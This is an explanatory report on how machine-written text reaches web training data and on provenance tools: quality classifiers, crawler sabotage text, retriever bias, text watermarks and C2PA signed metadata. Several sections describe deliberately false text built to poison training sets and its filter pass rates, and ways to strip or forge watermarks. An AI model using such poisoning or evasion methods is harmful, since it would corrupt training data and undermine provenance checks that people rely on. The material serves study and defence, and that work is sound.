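Allaham and Diakopoulos review earlier audits that found chatbots giving fabricated links and inaccurate citations. If someone publishes such an answer, the text keeps a phrase like "according to" and the name of a source. Extracting text for training usually strips the links, so the wording that remains is the same whether or not the source exists.

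Citations have not visibly disappeared from the web as a whole. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of outbound links per thousand words and the machine-written share of each month's sample. They did not check whether the linked pages supported the text.

### What quality filters let through

Machine-written text has to pass a quality filter before it reaches a model. Many developers now use classifiers that score a page by its wording, so using a machine to improve the wording can also raise the score.

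In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) prompted Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, to rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. Three quality classifiers then scored both versions of each page from 0 to 5 for educational value.

| Classifier | Average score, original page | Average score, rewritten page | Pages that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
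|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

A score of 3 is a common threshold for keeping a page, so the last column shows how many rejected pages would have entered the training set after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tested with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The experiment does not prove that all these pages deserved rejection, because the rewriting model may sometimes have added or corrected information despite its instructions, and clearer prose can make a page more educational.

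Part of the problem is how developers build these classifiers. People are too slow to label enough pages, so developers have a large model score them and train a smaller one to reproduce the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages by the same written criteria. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made a big difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

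Another widely used classifier learned directly from machine-written examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of filtering Common Crawl, trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic collection of instructions and responses. The other half were popular answers from a Reddit community that explains things in simple terms. The classifier therefore rates text higher when it resembles a chatbot's answer.

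This can count against human journalism. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and looked at pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high-quality. Many were well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to associate the news article format with low quality, and news articles are among the pages most likely to name an author and date.

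#### Text that is wrong on purpose

Some website owners try to sabotage AI training by serving false text to crawlers. This text severely tests whether filters notice errors. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 documents from a service that produces such text and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the prose.

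The researchers ran the code through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing language models. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. Of the checked documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

The result for prose depended on the pipeline. The table also covers text from crawler tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages.

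| Share of documents kept | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DataComp-LM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately false prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit text | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the false prose imitates technical documentation, so the third row is the fairest comparison. The C4 pipeline kept the genuine and false versions at similar rates, and the FineWeb pipeline kept more of the false version. The DataComp-LM pipeline removed almost everything in the table, but not because its classifier detected the errors. On its own, that classifier passed 42.6% of the false prose and only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

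Very little of this material has turned up in a finished training set. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from one tarpit in those crawls, and one of them had reached FineWeb. That matches the researchers' own test of FineWeb's filters, in which roughly 3% of the tarpit's archived pages passed.

These tools are designed to produce errors or waste a crawler's time, so the defect rates are not evidence about ordinary machine-written pages. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a model on the output.

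### Search rankings

Search engines affect provenance indirectly, because people link to and quote the pages they find. If search engines ranked machine-written pages above human-written ones, the machine-written pages would collect links and citations faster.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers, the models that find and rank passages for a search query. The 14 test datasets paired human-written passages with machine-written versions that had the same meaning. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Each of these five ranked the machine-written passages higher on all 14 datasets, although not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight had no consistent preference.

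The researchers then trained three of those eight retrievers on MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries and relevant passages, and all three shifted towards machine-written text on most datasets. One explanation is that the passages marked as relevant are more fluent and predictable than the rest, as machine-written passages are. A retriever that learns to associate fluency with relevance will score machine-written text higher. However, predictability alone explains very little of the effect, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03.

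The preference also depends on the training data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) confirmed that training on MS MARCO shifts retrievers towards machine-written text, but found that training on another collection, NQ320K, shifts them towards human-written text. A search company could therefore reduce or reverse the bias by changing its training examples.

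Bing did not favor mostly machine-written sites in 2025, but it also did little to rank them lower. He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions and examined the top 20 results for each. Mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. At least one appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions.

Machine-written pages can still fill most of the top search results when a model writes them for search engines. Yu and colleagues told their model to act as a specialist in search optimisation and gave it important keywords from the original pages. They added its articles one at a time to the ten original pages for each question. When the new articles made up half of the collection, they filled 68% of the top ten results under BM25, an older ranking formula based on matching words, and 76% when a language model ranked the pages. At two thirds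 of the collection, they filled about 80% under both methods.

Meanwhile, the accuracy of a chatbot that answered from these results hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model as ranker. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the human-written sources had gone.

### Accuracy and diversity on the web

Dolezal and colleagues did not find that the error rate rose with the machine-written share of the web. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each website in their 33 monthly samples, and 50 people searched for evidence for or against the claims. The share of refuted claims tended to be slightly lower when the machine-written share was higher, but the correlation (−0.19, p = 0.27) could easily have arisen by chance.

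This is the best evidence so far against a general decline in accuracy, but the test was not sensitive. Each fact-checker covered five articles, which comes to fewer than eight articles a month, so a single bad article could noticeably change a month's error rate. The study also compared whole months and did not report separate error rates for human-written and machine-written sites.

Even if a solid study found that accuracy had not changed, it would not settle the argument about style. In the worked example, half the pages are reliable both before and after models rewrite the other half, so a fact-checker would find the same error rate. The argument depends on whether the errors now appear in text that looks more reliable.

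Dolezal and colleagues also compared websites by the three-character sequences in their text, a rough measure of style that can't separate formal from informal writing. The sites became slightly more alike as the machine-written share rose, but the correlation of 0.24 was not statistically significant. They also became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone, and both of these effects were significant. Most of the American adults the researchers surveyed believed that accuracy and variety of style were falling as well.

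The change is also uneven. Visokay and colleagues found that the domains best connected to the rest of the web are the least likely to carry machine-written text. A developer who gave those domains more weight, or added their names to the training text, could keep much of the older evidence about reliability. Otherwise, a model has to tell central sites from peripheral ones by their wording, which language models imitate well.

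### Large models and junk data

Another objection is that a large enough model doesn't need bad data filtered out. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and went through the data enough times. The measure was the average prediction penalty on three other collections of text, so a better result means the model predicted that text better, not necessarily that its answers were more truthful.

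Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They estimate from the trend that training on an entire unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on RefinedWeb, a standard filtered set, at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is around 2,000 times the computation they cite for the largest current training runs, so developers still have reason to filter for now.

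The researchers also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest models. Larger models trained with the random strings did almost as well as those trained without them, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually benefited from moderate amounts of the shuffled text. A shuffled page still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, so a model can learn something from it. These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk did less damage when the model saw each useful fact more often.

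The proposed explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to process good and bad text separately. The mathematical version of this argument assumes that the two can be told apart perfectly. One experimental result supports the explanation. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage over the one trained without them at the first word of a document, when nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order.

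A model's robustness to junk in training data seems to depend on signals in the text. A false claim in a well-written article lacks the obvious signs that mark random letters as junk within the first few tokens. Mohri and colleagues also say that false content could be harmful if it looks identical to good text. They expect that a model trained on enough statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France would learn that it is.

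They argue that such text was rare in their data. For questions from four subjects in a standard test of knowledge, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had a model classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The balance favoured the correct answer even more in the other three subjects. But all their data came from before 2023, when very little of the web was machine-written, and they say it is unclear whether more machine-written text would be harmful.

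### Checking the content directly

Weaker signals would matter less if models could judge a claim on its merits. In a second test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, screened out most of the false text. The researchers had a model write articles and replace some of the facts with plausible false ones, and these articles eventually made up two thirds of the collection. BM25 placed them in 19% of the top ten positions, while GPT-5-nano placed them in less than 0.1%. Even when the chatbot was given BM25's results, it cited almost none of the altered articles.

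Other material is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers for finding defects in the deliberately false code and prose. Agreement between each model and the human verdict, adjusted for chance, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The three human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92. Some defects were small, such as two lines of code in the wrong order, and a model could easily miss them if it picked up only the general meaning.

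Models can also fail to discount a source after being told that it is unreliable. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources and ignore the untrustworthy one. When the reliable source was a Reuters article, the unreliable one still influenced 24% of the summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% of those by Llama 3.3. No model tested ignored unreliable sources completely.

Newer models differ widely in how much weight they give claims of authority. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source with a stated record of accuracy. Google's Gemma followed the source in 1.3% of cases when its stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. The stated accuracy made little difference to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Following a source with a 90% record can be reasonable, but here the only evidence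 of that record was a sentence in the prompt, which anyone could have written.

All these tests gave a model time to examine a few documents. Pretraining has no separate step in which the model checks a page, so a developer would have to run another model over the data first, which would take considerable computation for trillions of tokens. The model would also need other evidence to check the page against. A model can reject a wrong capital city because it has seen the right one thousands of times. But if a page reports the result of last week's council vote in a small town, the only other accounts may be rewordings of that page.

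## Watermarks in machine-written text

AI companies have begun to mark the text their models write. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but someone with the right key can detect. The name comes from papermaking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces watermarks to 13th-century Italy, where the wire moulds that papermakers dipped into pulp left distinctive marks in the sheets. Historians now use these marks to date old paper.

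When web pages are turned into training data, a text watermark survives better than most records of origin. Extraction usually strips meta tags and links but keeps the words, and the watermark is a pattern in the words. However, it only connects a text to one company's models. It gives no information about the author, the date or the sources, or about whether the text is true.

### The green-list watermark

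The green list is the easiest method to follow. Kirchenbauer (2023) introduced it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random. The watermark changes this step:

1. Software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, for example the last two, to produce a number.
2. This number sets a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ of all tokens.
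3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ, which makes the model more likely to choose one.
4. Once the model has chosen, the last two tokens are different, so the next position gets a new green list.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used γ = 0.25 and δ = 3. This value of δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e³, or about 20, which raises a 25% chance of a green token to 87%. But if the model gives a red token a 99.9% chance, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 2%, and the model nearly always writes the word it would have written without the watermark.

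The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In text written without the key, about a share γ of the tokens should be green by chance. If *G* of a passage's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

which gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the chance level.

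Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position, and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. An unmarked passage of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Under the usual normal approximation, about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high.

That is strong evidence about a single passage, but training sets contain billions of pages. With a threshold of 130 green tokens, the detector would wrongly flag roughly 11,000 of a billion human-written pages of this length (about 13,000 by exact calculation). If a developer tested every page against ten companies' keys at the same threshold, false alarms would rise about tenfold, to 110,000. Detectors that work without a key do far worse. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, which would be 45 million in a billion.

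Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. If 65% of the tokens in marked text are green, a 400-token passage has about 260 green tokens, and z is 6.0. Only about one human-written passage in a billion would score that high. A 200-token passage with the same average share would fall below the threshold of 130 green tokens almost half the time, so keeping false alarms rare on short texts means missing many watermarks.

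The formula also assumes that each token is independent evidence. Web pages often repeat menus and standard notices, which breaks this assumption. The same words always get the same colours, so a repeated phrase that happens to be mostly green could count fifty times. The usual remedy, which Sander and colleagues also apply, is to score each distinct sequence of tokens only once.

### SynthID-Text and other unbiased watermarks

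A green list makes some words more common than they would otherwise be, which can lower the quality of the text. The methods that Google and Anthropic use avoid this by changing only where the randomness comes from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random to the players, but anyone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the game followed its digits.

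SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. It then uses the watermarking key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, it compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. With eight candidates, this takes three rounds, and the winning token is added to the text. To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and tests whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

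A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why this favours no word overall. Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey". If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which happens 25% of the time, so "overcast" has a 75% chance of winning. Its chance is 25% if the scores are reversed and 50% if they are equal. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original 50% chance.

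The winning word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Each further round adds evidence of the watermark, but less than the one before, because the surviving candidates become more alike. When the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same, so the tournament adds no evidence.

An older method, proposed by Scott Aaronson in 2022, allows an exact calculation of how much each word contributes. The key and the preceding tokens give every token *v* a number *R* between 0 and 1 that looks random. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

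*R*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave that token. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, show that each token's chance of being picked, averaged over keys, is still exactly *p*. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for all the tokens in a text. An unmarked token adds 1 on average. A marked token adds 1.5 if the model was choosing evenly between two words and 2.9 if it was choosing evenly among ten, but only 1 if there was no choice.

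Aaronson's method always produces the same answer to the same prompt, which users of a chatbot would notice. SynthID-Text keeps some real randomness, and so does TextSeal, a method from researchers at Meta that switches between two keys at random. OpenAI's method, textGrain, sets an explicit limit on how much the watermark may restrict the model's choice of words. In an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, told 樊 (2026) that a stronger watermark needs more influence over the choice of words, so the model's answers may vary less.

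Readers don't seem to notice these watermarks. According to Anthropic, Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. Sander, Chang and colleagues collected 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages for TextSeal and found no perceptible loss of quality.

### Short, predictable and edited text

All these methods work only where the model could reasonably have chosen another word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's *Principia*. Only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Code and mathematics contain many places where the next word is fixed in this way.

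A watermark's pattern is mostly in the phrasing, and many of the words that state the facts carry little of it. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's claims in her own words produces unmarked text, even though the chatbot is still one of its sources.

Passage length also affects detection in practice. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's results for textGrain on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates were substantially lower where the model had less choice of words, as in mathematics.

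These results are for a target false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10 million false alarms in a billion human-written pages.

Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. If the green list depends on the last two tokens, replacing one token also changes the green lists for the next two. Replacing 10% of the tokens in a 400-token passage at random therefore removes the signal from about 27% of the positions and lowers a z-score of 6.0 to 4.4. Replacing 25% affects about 58% of the positions and lowers the z-score to 2.5. OpenAI measured a similar decline for textGrain on 400-token texts. 樊 reports that the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

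Translation and thorough rewriting can remove a watermark. OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 but had not released it. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said such changes made the watermark "trivial" to bypass. OpenAI also worried that it could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

A watermark can also be too diluted to detect. Suppose a 4,000-token page contains a 400-token machine-written section, and 65% of that section's tokens are green. The section alone has a z of 6.0. But only half of the other 3,600 tokens are green, so the whole page has 2,060 green tokens out of 4,000, and z falls to 1.9. To address this, TextSeal searches for marked stretches within a document. Sander, Chang and colleagues report that it still found them with confidence when they made up only a tenth of the text. A developer filtering training data could then remove one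 section and keep the rest of the page.

Someone can also forge a watermark on human-written text. Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at ETH Zurich learned enough about some watermarks to remove or imitate them. They did not test Anthropic's watermark. If developers began to discard marked pages, a forger could keep accurate pages out of training sets, for example by publishing marked copies of them.

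### Who marks text now

Google was already marking some of Gemini's text when an EU requirement to mark machine-written content took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in response, but with very different coverage.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide, because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It uses a version of SynthID-Text for this. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and several models released before the EU's marking requirement began. The watermark also applies when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

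Six older models may not watermark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. The watermark may also be undetectable in very short or heavily edited passages.

A detected watermark shows only that Claude probably processed the text. When Claude translates an article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though a person wrote the original. When Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for a watermark to be detectable. Between these cases, detection depends on how much Claude rewrites. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers could add an AI watermark to their own press releases just by asking Claude to tidy them up.

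Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Rival developers who want to clean their training data are not on the list.

#### Google

According to Search Engine Journal, Google says that SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and website. ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* goes further, saying that it marks most of Google's AI-generated text. Google has published the code for its text watermark, but the code can't be used to identify Gemini's output without the key.

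Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The tool checks photos, video and audio for watermarks from Google and several other companies (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Simons does not list text among the supported formats. The tool also bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so it would be of little use for filtering a web crawl even if it accepted text.

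#### OpenAI

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI said it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, these products do not watermark text by default. Businesses using OpenAI's API can turn on the watermark for some models in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

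Researchers and expert organisations can apply for approval to use OpenAI's detector. It reports whether a text contains an OpenAI watermark but does not identify the user or reveal the prompt. The company also plans to open-source textGrain. Other developers could then use the method, as with SynthID-Text, but they would still need OpenAI's key to detect OpenAI's watermark.

#### Meta, Microsoft and open-weight models

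Meta and Microsoft signed the same EU code of practice as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Search Engine Journal looked for the two companies' policies on marking text and had found none as of 13 August 2026. Researchers at Meta have published TextSeal and its code, but this does not show that Meta's products use it.

| Company | Text with a watermark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
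| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | No public tool for text |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API text if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Meta and Microsoft | No policy found as of August 2026 | No text detector found |

Open-weight models are harder to watermark. Software normally adds the watermark as the model picks each token, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves can leave it out. Researchers have tried to solve this by training a model to produce the watermark itself, which builds it into the weights, but users could weaken it through further training. Developers also cannot add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

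### Using watermarks to sort training data

A developer with access to the right detectors could check each page for watermarks after extracting its text and before tokenising it. The simplest response to a watermark is to drop the page, but the developer could also use it less often in training, or keep it and add a label.

Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, roughly the share in the August 2026 crawl, and models with watermarks wrote half of them. Detectors that find 80% of those watermarks with almost no false alarms would flag about 96 pages. Dropping these pages would reduce the machine-written share from 24% to about 16%. If the developer kept them but trained on each one a quarter as often as on other pages, the share would be about 18%.

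This example assumes that the developer can use every company's detector, but a company can normally check only for its own watermark. Even companies that use the same method can't read each other's watermarks, because they have different keys. If a company's own models wrote a fifth of the machine-written pages, dropping the ones it could find would lower the machine-written share only to 21%.

AI companies have reason to keep their watermark keys secret, because anyone with a key could put the watermark on other text, which would make it worthless as evidence. Kirchenbauer suggests letting outsiders check text through an API without seeing the key. A shared service could in principle cover several companies, but it would need to handle billions of pages, whereas current detectors mostly serve people with a particular text to check.

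Dropping watermarked pages also removes useful text. A Spanish researcher might write a paper herself and have Claude translate it into English. The translation would carry a watermark throughout, and a filter would discard it along with pages that a model had made up. Using marked pages less often reduces this loss but still treats the paper and the invented pages alike.

A developer could keep all the text and label the watermarked pages by putting the same special token in front of each one. The model could then learn how those pages differ from the rest. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the token would reduce the harm from junk only if the marked pages were mostly junk. If they were as useful as other pages, the label would mainly teach the model to recognise their style.

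An absent watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. In the example with access to all the detectors, about 16% of the unmarked pages are machine-written. Some came from models that don't add a watermark, and others lost theirs through editing or were too short for a detectable one.

The share would be even higher in older crawls. ChatGPT had been available for almost four years before OpenAI announced textGrain, and no company can add a watermark to text already on other people's websites. If only a tenth of the machine-written pages in an older collection came from models with watermarks, the same detectors would only reduce the machine-written share from 24% to 22.5%.

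### Traces in models trained on marked text

Watermarks can also show what a model was trained on. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call marked text "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in models trained on it. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% marked text.

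An ordinary watermark detector did not work well on the second model's output. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the model can't learn a general preference for green tokens. It can learn only that a certain token often follows two others, and only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

The researchers therefore tested the model on combinations it was likely to have seen. They fed it marked text from the first model and, at each position, checked whether its predicted next token was on the green list. They scored up to millions of tokens, counting each combination once. When 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked, the probability of such a strong result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

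The test worked even when the researchers knew little about which texts the second model had trained on. When the model had trained on only 0.1% of the marked text they had on record, the probability of getting such a result by chance was still between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. When it had trained on 10%, the probability was below 10⁻³⁰. The test was much stronger when the researchers could see the model's predictions directly, as with an open-weight model, than when they could see only its output text.

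Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed that the model was fine-tuned on marked text. Its average score on four tests was 15.8% after fine-tuning on no marked text and 15.7% after fine-tuning on only marked text. The model's own output would probably not have been mistaken for the first model's either, because the trace was barely detectable in it. On this evidence, a model that learns from some of Claude's text will not start producing text that Anthropic's detector attributes to Claude.

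The TextSeal researchers found a similar trace after distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger model's answers. Companies could use this to find out whether a competitor had copied their models. In 2025, Tom Sander, a lead author of both studies, and his colleagues also used radioactivity to check whether questions from a standard test had leaked into a model's training data.

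The 5% result comes from fine-tuning and does not carry over directly to pretraining. About 700,000 of the 14 million tokens in that mixture were marked, all with the same key. A web-scale training set has trillions of tokens, and its marked pages come from several companies with different keys. The model would also see much more unmarked text containing the same word combinations, which could erase the preference for green tokens. However, even if only a small share of a web-scale set were marked, that could be far more than 700,000 tokens, and someone with the key could test the model on more of them.

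If the trace survives pretraining, a developer could check a filter by looking for its own watermark in the finished model. A clear trace would mean that marked pages had got through the filter. Finding no trace would be less informative, because the filter might have missed only a few pages, or pages written by other companies' models.

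## Signed metadata and the rules that require marking

Signed metadata can record who published a text, when, and from which sources, which a watermark cannot do. It is a statement about a file's origin with a cryptographic signature, so anyone can check who made the statement and whether the file has changed since. However, it is stored separately from the text, in the part of a web page that text extraction normally discards.

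Ordinary metadata has no such protection. The HTML of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) names Gael Camba as the author, but anyone who republishes the page can change the name, and readers of the copy couldn't tell.

### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Its public name is Content Credentials. If Euronews used it for this article, the publishing software would work in four steps:

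1. It records statements about the article, called assertions. They might give the publisher and the date, and say whether a generative model produced the text.
2. It computes a hash of the article, which is a number of fixed length that depends on every character. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered article happens to produce the same number is about one in 10⁷⁷. The hash therefore binds the assertions to this exact content.
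3. It combines the hash and the assertions into a claim, and signs the claim with Euronews' private key. A certificate from a recognised authority connects the key to Euronews.
4. It packs everything into a manifest, which goes into the file or into a separate online store.

A manifest can also include the manifests of earlier files used to make the new file. C2PA calls these earlier files ingredients. If the article reproduced a signed press release, for example, a reader could check the release's signature too. This would preserve part of the chain of sources.

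The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, also sets out how to check a manifest. The checking software finds the newest manifest and its claim, then verifies the signature and the time-stamp. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate, examines the assertions and ingredients, and finally compares the content with the hash. It also needs a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. Anyone can create a key and sign a file as "Euronews", but the software will not treat the signer as trusted without a certificate from a listed authority.

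### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the claim and that the content has not changed since. Signatures would fix some weaknesses of domain names as source labels. A signing key does not transfer with a domain, so a developer could tell the nonprofit's pages on CGS.org from the generic blog posts that replaced them. Signatures would also make it harder for outsiders to publish false claims under a reliable publisher's name.

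The signature does not show that the article is true. A magazine could sign a column that falsely says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and every check of the signature would still succeed.

Signed metadata also doesn't show that no model wrote the text. The signer may be mistaken or lying about how the text was produced. If a reporter pastes a chatbot's draft into the newspaper's system, the software may sign it as the reporter's own work. A newspaper could also sign articles that it attributes to invented reporters.

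Dates are more dependable, because a separate time-stamping service can confirm them. C2PA's implementation guidance describes manifests meant to give "proof of existence" at a trusted time, for instance when the original signer was offline. A text with a trusted time-stamp from before a model's release cannot be that model's work. But nobody can obtain one retroactively, so if a publisher signs its 2015 articles today, the time-stamp proves only that they existed today.

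### Signing text

C2PA began with images, video and audio, whose file formats have room for a manifest. Plain text is harder because it has nowhere to put one. According to the documentation for a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the specification defines three methods for text.

The method for web pages puts the manifest in the HTML or links to it from there. The method for structured text, such as Markdown or program code, puts it in a comment or in the block of settings at the top of the file. *c2pa-structured-text*, the documentation for another library, shows this manifest as encoded text between a line that marks its beginning and one that marks its end.

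The third method is for text with no file around it, such as a message or a pasted paragraph. It hides the manifest in variation selectors, which are invisible Unicode characters that normally adjust how the preceding character looks. There are 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as the visible characters in an 800-word article. The hidden characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but the specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible (*c2pa_unstructured_text*).

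A publisher can also keep manifests in an online repository and leave the text unchanged. Someone with a copy of the text would then need a way to find its manifest, such as a link or a fingerprint of the content.

Few publishers seem to use any of these methods for articles. News organisations have mostly applied Content Credentials to photographs and video. The BBC, for example, began attaching them to some verified footage in 2024. The text methods appear mainly in tools for software developers, so publishers could adopt them, but a crawler is unlikely to find them in articles for now.

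### Where a signed article loses its record

Suppose Euronews had signed the exact text of its article. The table follows the record from the website to a training set.

| What happens to the article | Manifest in the HTML | Manifest in invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl stores the page in a WARC file | Kept, though a linked manifest needs a separate download | Kept |
| A reader copies the whole article into a blog | Lost | Kept, unless the blog's software removes the characters |
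| A reader copies two paragraphs | Lost | Lost, or no longer matches the text |
| Another site reprints it with a new headline | Usually lost | May remain, but no longer matches the text |
| A developer extracts the main text | Lost | May remain, but changes in spacing can break the match |
| Software tokenises the text | Already gone | Thousands of meaningless tokens, if still there |

A harmless change to the text has the same effect on the hash check as a fraudulent one. If a partner site corrects a spelling mistake, the original signature no longer matches. The partner could sign its own manifest and list the Euronews version as an ingredient, but every site in the chain would have to do the same. A developer who later removes duplicates and keeps a copy at random can easily discard a signed original and keep an unsigned reprint.

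The invisible characters take up tokens in training data and give the model no useful information. A developer therefore has good reason to delete them during cleaning, which also deletes the manifest they contain.

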